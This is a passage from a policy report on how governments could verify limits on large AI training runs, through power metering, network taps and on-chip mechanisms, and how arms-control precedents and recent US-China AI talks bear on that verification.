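| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 34% |
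| Any hidden work resembles one of two AI workloads that the team measured | 7.1% |
| The chip was active throughout, so its background power stayed in a narrower range | 5.9% |

The first figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster number format than the declared work. These figures are worst-case limits, and the most the team hid in a trial was 41%. But the lower figures depend on conditions that are hard to meet. Re-running the work helps only if inspectors also know the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method can yet determine. Without it, the limit stays near 100%. The third row depends on an assumption about what a cheater would want to do, which inspectors can't check.

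Even 5.9% is a lot at a large site. If a site had 200,000 of the chips in the earlier example, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, 5.9% of their capacity over 100 days would be about 10^26 FLOP, as much as the entire forbidden training run in that example. This is only an illustration, because the study measured single chips and gives no limit for a whole data centre. It suggests that power readings could support other evidence about total compute but wouldn't be enough on their own to enforce a threshold.

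### Why some plans would allow only inference at first

A complete ban on training at a site is easier to check than a limit on the size of training runs, because under a ban any power pattern that looks like training is suspicious. If the site is allowed to train small models, the meter will also pick up legal runs, and inspectors will have to work out how large each one is, which is hard to do from power readings.

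Inference is also easier to re-run than training. An answer depends on fixed weights and a user's request, so inspectors can pick one answer and repeat the calculation. Repeating part of a large training run could tie up much of a data centre.

Slow network connections could provide another safeguard. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow links to everything else. A thousand-word answer takes up several kilobytes, while a full update to a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, takes up 200 gigabytes. The slow links would therefore carry answers easily but slow down training across many groups. Inspectors could install such limits with small changes to existing equipment and wouldn't need to see any code. The protection would weaken if developers learned to train with fewer or smaller exchanges between groups, which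 they are already working on.

An inference-only rule has another gap. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training then favours the successful ones. Generating those attempts is inference, so a permitted site could secretly produce material for training elsewhere. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests requiring proof that declared work fills more than 95% of the chips' computing time, wiping their memory every few minutes, and recomputing outputs to find hidden data. Its author guesses that any one of these measures would block training with current algorithms, and that getting around them would take at least a year. The guess doesn't account for rapid research by AI systems, which could shorten that time. Starting with an inference-only rule would therefore give governments time to develop better checks, but they couldn't count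 on the rule staying effective.

### On-chip mechanisms and the fear of back doors

Evidence from inside the chip would be the most detailed. In a 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), *Secure, Governable Chips*, Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed building secure mechanisms into AI chips. They argued that much of the necessary technology already existed in some form but needed to be made much harder to tamper with.

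In a study for the research organisation RAND that same year, Kulp and colleagues examined two designs. With "offline licensing", a chip would stop working at full capacity unless its owner regularly obtained a new licence. With a "fixed set", a chip could connect at high speed only to a predetermined group of other chips, so that owners couldn't combine many small purchases into a large training cluster. Both designs go beyond verification, because they limit what the chip can do as well as reporting on it.

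Nvidia objects to this power over other people's hardware. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that Nvidia's chips had no back doors or kill switches and should not have them. He argued that hackers and hostile states would exploit any such feature, and that a single built-in control would create a single point of failure.

A few days earlier, the Cyberspace Administration of China had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip it designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. That May, members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification on advanced chips sold abroad.

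Nvidia's argument is strongest against remote shutdown. A log that inspectors read on site, with the owner present, gives nobody a way to shut the chips down remotely. Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that no single government could disable another's chips. However, China would still have to trust that an American company's chip contained only the agreed features, and the United States would have the same concern about a Chinese chip.

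Careful inspection may not settle those doubts. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey which found that no single technique can reliably rule out sabotage by a highly capable state. For example, an attacker might alter the chemical make-up of a few transistors during manufacture, which a software update couldn't repair.

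With off-chip devices, the two sides don't have to rely on the chip maker. They can design and examine the equipment together and fit some versions to chips already in use. A network tap or power meter is also much simpler than an AI chip, so a saboteur has fewer places to hide something.

Cankaya and colleagues propose a network tap that needs no processor trusted by both sides. It would sit between the data centre and the outside world and fingerprint all traffic in both directions. Glass splitters would divide the light in the optical cables, so that the data centre's owner could check every fingerprint before it reached the inspectors and make sure nothing else left with it. Like the bubbles in the warhead test, the splitters replace electronics that one side would have to take on trust. The inspectors would later choose fingerprints at random, and the owner would supply the original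 data to a secure facility for checking. With 3,200 checks, the inspectors would have a 96% chance of catching an owner who had misreported 0.1% of the records.

The tap would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the data centre, but it wouldn't stop the work itself. Inspectors would still have to watch the building for hidden cables and transmitters, and somebody would have to build the secure facility. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. In a separate note on *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya recommends starting with inference, because engineers don't yet know whether splitters will work on the much faster connections between chips.

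*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that if states made a serious effort, they could be using special-purpose equipment of this kind to verify rules on data centres within a few years. This is a forecast, since states have yet to build and install the equipment at scale. Governments that waited for a crisis before starting would have to rely on inspectors, informants and intelligence agencies until the equipment was ready.

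## Would states accept such checks, and do other treaties offer a better model?

Governments would have to agree to these checks, and they have rarely agreed to limit their arms. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Checks have to reveal enough to detect cheating, but the same access can show a rival where to bomb, which defences are weak or whom to recruit as a spy.

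### How much openness a deal needs

Coe and Vaynman's mathematical model has one state that might secretly arm and another that watches it. If we leave out the model's discount for future payoffs, the first state has no reason to cheat in secret when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an effort that hasn't succeeded yet. G is how much better off the cheating state would be after succeeding than after getting caught, k is the cost of the effort, and S is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance. The left side is the reward the cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain from cheating.

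With made-up values of 10 for S, 50 for G and 1 for k, if a secret effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, the watching state needs at least a 33% chance of detecting it. Faster AI progress could double the chance of success to 20%, and the state would then need an 88% chance of detection if nothing else changed. The model also assumes that arming costs money. This is true of missiles, but a large training run may earn more than it costs, which would make k negative and cheating more tempting.

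A deal can also fail if inspections reveal too much, because the inspecting state may then do better by attacking or racing ahead than by keeping the deal. No deal is possible when one side needs more openness than the other can safely allow.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that guarded him, at a time when the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could see in the dockyards. They didn't limit aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to making bombers and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks were. In the 1980s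 the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then decided it couldn't accept such inspections of its own sites. The INF Treaty became possible after both sides settled for narrower access, such as the gate checks at Votkinsk.

Domestic politics might explain some of these failures equally well. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block a deal only because the trade-off keeps monitoring too weak to satisfy them, but this claim is hard to test.

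By their criteria, AI data centres are a mixed case. Inspections are least risky for the host when they cover a few large sites run by civilian companies, and many big AI sites fit that description. They are riskier when what inspectors are looking for resembles civilian goods or sits beside other secrets. Both problems apply to AI chips, though Baker thinks better chip checks could make the secrecy problem manageable.

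### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have needed to visit some suspicious sites. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept. Neither came from a technical expert, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, so agreeing on five inspections might not have saved the ban. They instead signed a treaty that left out underground tests, and both continued testing underground for more than 25 years.

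Daley expects a similar dispute over AI, made harder because AI tools will get better both at spotting a forbidden training run in a data centre's records and at working out a rival's methods from those records. If the two sides respond by sharing less, there will be more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the treaty can use to demand more access.

This argument applies mainly to checks that need the host's own records. According to Coe and Vaynman, better satellites instead helped arms control in the Cold War by allowing the superpowers to agree on missile limits in 1972 without inspectors, after similar talks had failed in 1964. Daley's argument would also be much weaker if engineers could build checks that show only whether a state broke the rules, since better analysis could then reveal little else.

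Daley also asks which states would want a deal. Two states that expect to remain close in AI capability could both gain from advance warning of each other's large training runs. But a state that expects its lead to become permanent would weaken that lead by accepting monitoring. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the other state can secure compliance by making concessions on other issues. With AI, the trailing state would have to offer something worth as much as a decisive lead, and the leader would have to believe that the concessions would continue after its lead was gone.

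Panda and McKeon agree that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, but they advise AI researchers to prepare the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely. Nuclear history supports this advice. An international group of experts began designing a seismic monitoring network in 1976, twenty years before diplomats finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites, and two years later a 1974 treaty limiting the size of tests came into force. If the scientists had waited for a political opening before starting work, it might have closed before they finished.

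Panda and McKeon see verification as one area where nuclear experience offers AI researchers useful guidance. Panda has reservations about the nuclear analogy in general, and wrote a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay with Chris LaRoche about its problems.

### International ownership

The first American plan for controlling nuclear weapons, in March 1946, proposed an international authority that would control uranium mining and run all the dangerous plants itself, leaving countries with safer work such as medical research. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, written by a group of advisers that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspection alone would be inadequate. If countries ran their own enrichment plants, inspectors would have to prove that a legal plant was serving an illegal purpose. Under the proposal, any national enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its stated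 purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no country could seize most of them and any seizure would warn the rest.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. Under the plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which was already trying to build its own bomb, refused to give up its veto and wanted the American bombs destroyed first. In December ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further. Baruch's changes made agreement harder, though Stalin might have rejected the original plan too.

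The advisers' reasoning about inspections applies well to AI. If one international project did all the training above a compute threshold, any run that large elsewhere would be a violation, and inspectors wouldn't have to judge its purpose. But the politics would be at least as hard as in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb and its government owned the technology. Today private companies in several countries own the leading models and the chips that run them.

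### Chemical plants and biology labs

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, may be a closer precedent because it covers a commercial industry. Some ingredients of nerve agents and mustard gas are also used to make plastics, inks and pesticides. The convention therefore lists chemicals by risk and sets amounts above which companies must report what they make and accept inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Under "managed access", a company can cover equipment or close off rooms if it finds another way to show that it is following the rules. Chemical companies helped to develop these procedures and took part in trial inspections during the negotiations, and AI companies could do the same for an AI treaty.

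The convention also gives every member the right to demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. Only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council can stop one. Formally, this right is much stronger than the one in the test-ban treaty, which requires a vote in favour of an inspection. Yet no member has demanded a challenge inspection, even though Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, observe that states don't use this right when a great power backs the violator. The accuser also risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing.

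The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans a whole class of weapons but has no formal verification. The Soviet Union joined but secretly built up a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president admitted the military's role only in 1992.

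Members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated from 1995 to 2001 over a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would do little to catch cheating but would expose biodefence work and companies' secrets. These objections match the tradeoff Coe and Vaynman describe between detecting cheating and protecting other secrets. Cheating is hard to catch because a small laboratory can grow a dangerous organism in days with the equipment that vaccine makers use, then destroy the evidence. Members also disagreed about export controls, so the protocol might have failed even with American support.

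A treaty on large-scale training could borrow a good deal from the Chemical Weapons Convention, because a training run that needs thousands of chips and many megawatts is more like a chemical plant. But a finished model that runs on a few dozen chips is more like a culture in a freezer, so a ban on possessing certain models would face most of the problems of the Biological Weapons Convention.

### An "IAEA for AI"

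In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". For any project above a threshold of ability or compute, the agency would inspect AI systems, require audits and test whether developers met safety standards. They suggested that companies could start following such rules voluntarily and individual countries could then adopt them.

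That leaves open how the agency would get power over a country that refused. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, but it gained the right to inspect most countries' whole nuclear industries only through the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. Each state still has to conclude its own safeguards agreement. An AI agency would need a similar treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to restrict large-scale training and dangerous research, which would make those two governments the source of the agency's authority.

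Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new agency modelled on the OPCW. They studied 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties and found that the parties inspected each other in 95% of the bilateral cases, while multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47% of the time. Their agency would continuously monitor electricity grids, chip exports and cloud services, and send inspectors when something looked unusual. Some alarms would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse another.

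The figures show which inspectors governments chose, not which ones catch more cheating. Automatic triggers would help with the reluctance that has kept governments from using challenge inspections for chemical weapons. But they could also send inspectors to investigate many false alarms, and a government could still refuse to let inspectors in, as Iran has done. The proposal does not address whether the United States and China would sign such a treaty.

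Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, writes that critics of an "IAEA for AI" usually point to differences in technology, enforcement and the role of states. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add practical problems. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI abilities also change every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their procedures, whereas those used by chemical weapons inspectors have mostly stayed the same since 1997.

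Krawec assesses 24 of the IAEA's tools separately, without arguing for or against a new agency. Without needing anyone's permission, researchers could soon build a public database of AI news, patents and chip shipments, like the one IAEA analysts use. Voluntary reporting by developers is moderately feasible because some already publish details of their models. Krawec gives a low rating to a compulsory inventory of the hardware in each data centre, the closest match to nuclear accounting, because no international body has the power to demand one.

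An agency would also need inspectors both sides trusted. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* suggests that countries such as Australia could help because they have no leading AI company of their own to favour. It concedes that China would be unlikely to see an American ally as neutral. Coe and Vaynman also think a trusted third party could ease the trade-off, but the CIA's infiltration of inspection teams in Iraq gives states a reason to be wary.

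At a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists proposed red lines for AI, including a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. They also asked governments to require registration of models and training runs above certain thresholds.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Governments can also take confidence-building measures, such as hotlines or notifications, which lower suspicion without proving compliance. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre argue for them in *AI and International Stability* (2021), which is mainly about military AI. They worry that an autonomous ship or aircraft could start a crisis by doing something its commanders never intended. They suggest measures including rules for encounters between autonomous craft, modelled on a 1972 US-Soviet agreement about incidents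 at sea, and a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. Such measures are easier to accept because states don't have to open their data centres, but they don't reveal secret training runs.

The United States and China have so far followed this more modest approach. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, China announced a government dialogue on AI as a formal result, but the United States at first issued no matching statement, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

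In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China alert each other to AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty, and that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks. Later that month both governments confirmed an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

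Bessent also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that the US Commerce Department had moved that week to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, and that Bessent wanted American labs to keep their lead. This is roughly how Daley would expect the country in the lead to behave.

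Neither government has announced any way to verify these commitments. In mid-November officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If one country kept quiet about an incident, the other might never know it should have been warned. A think tank paper, IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, proposes a fuller arrangement that would include technical officials and company representatives, with both sides reviewing incidents afterwards. That would make it more awkward to stay quiet about an incident, but it still wouldn't prove compliance.

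The promise about military decisions would be even harder to check. Inspectors would need to see inside command systems, which states would be especially reluctant to show a rival. An officer who approved every AI recommendation within seconds might also satisfy the promise's wording.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how the two countries could turn broad goals into specific claims that each could check. The Safe AI Forum, which also runs IDAIS, published the paper in November, with American, Chinese and European authors. It describes three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. These seem to correspond roughly to people reviewing a developer's work, technical evidence that a claim is true, and equipment in or around the data centre.

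The paper says that the methods vary in maturity and that finding ones both countries could accept will take more research, testing and contact with governments and companies. It also discusses how to develop verification tools that both sides would trust. American and Soviet scientists did something similar at each other's test sites in 1988, but they had their governments' permission.
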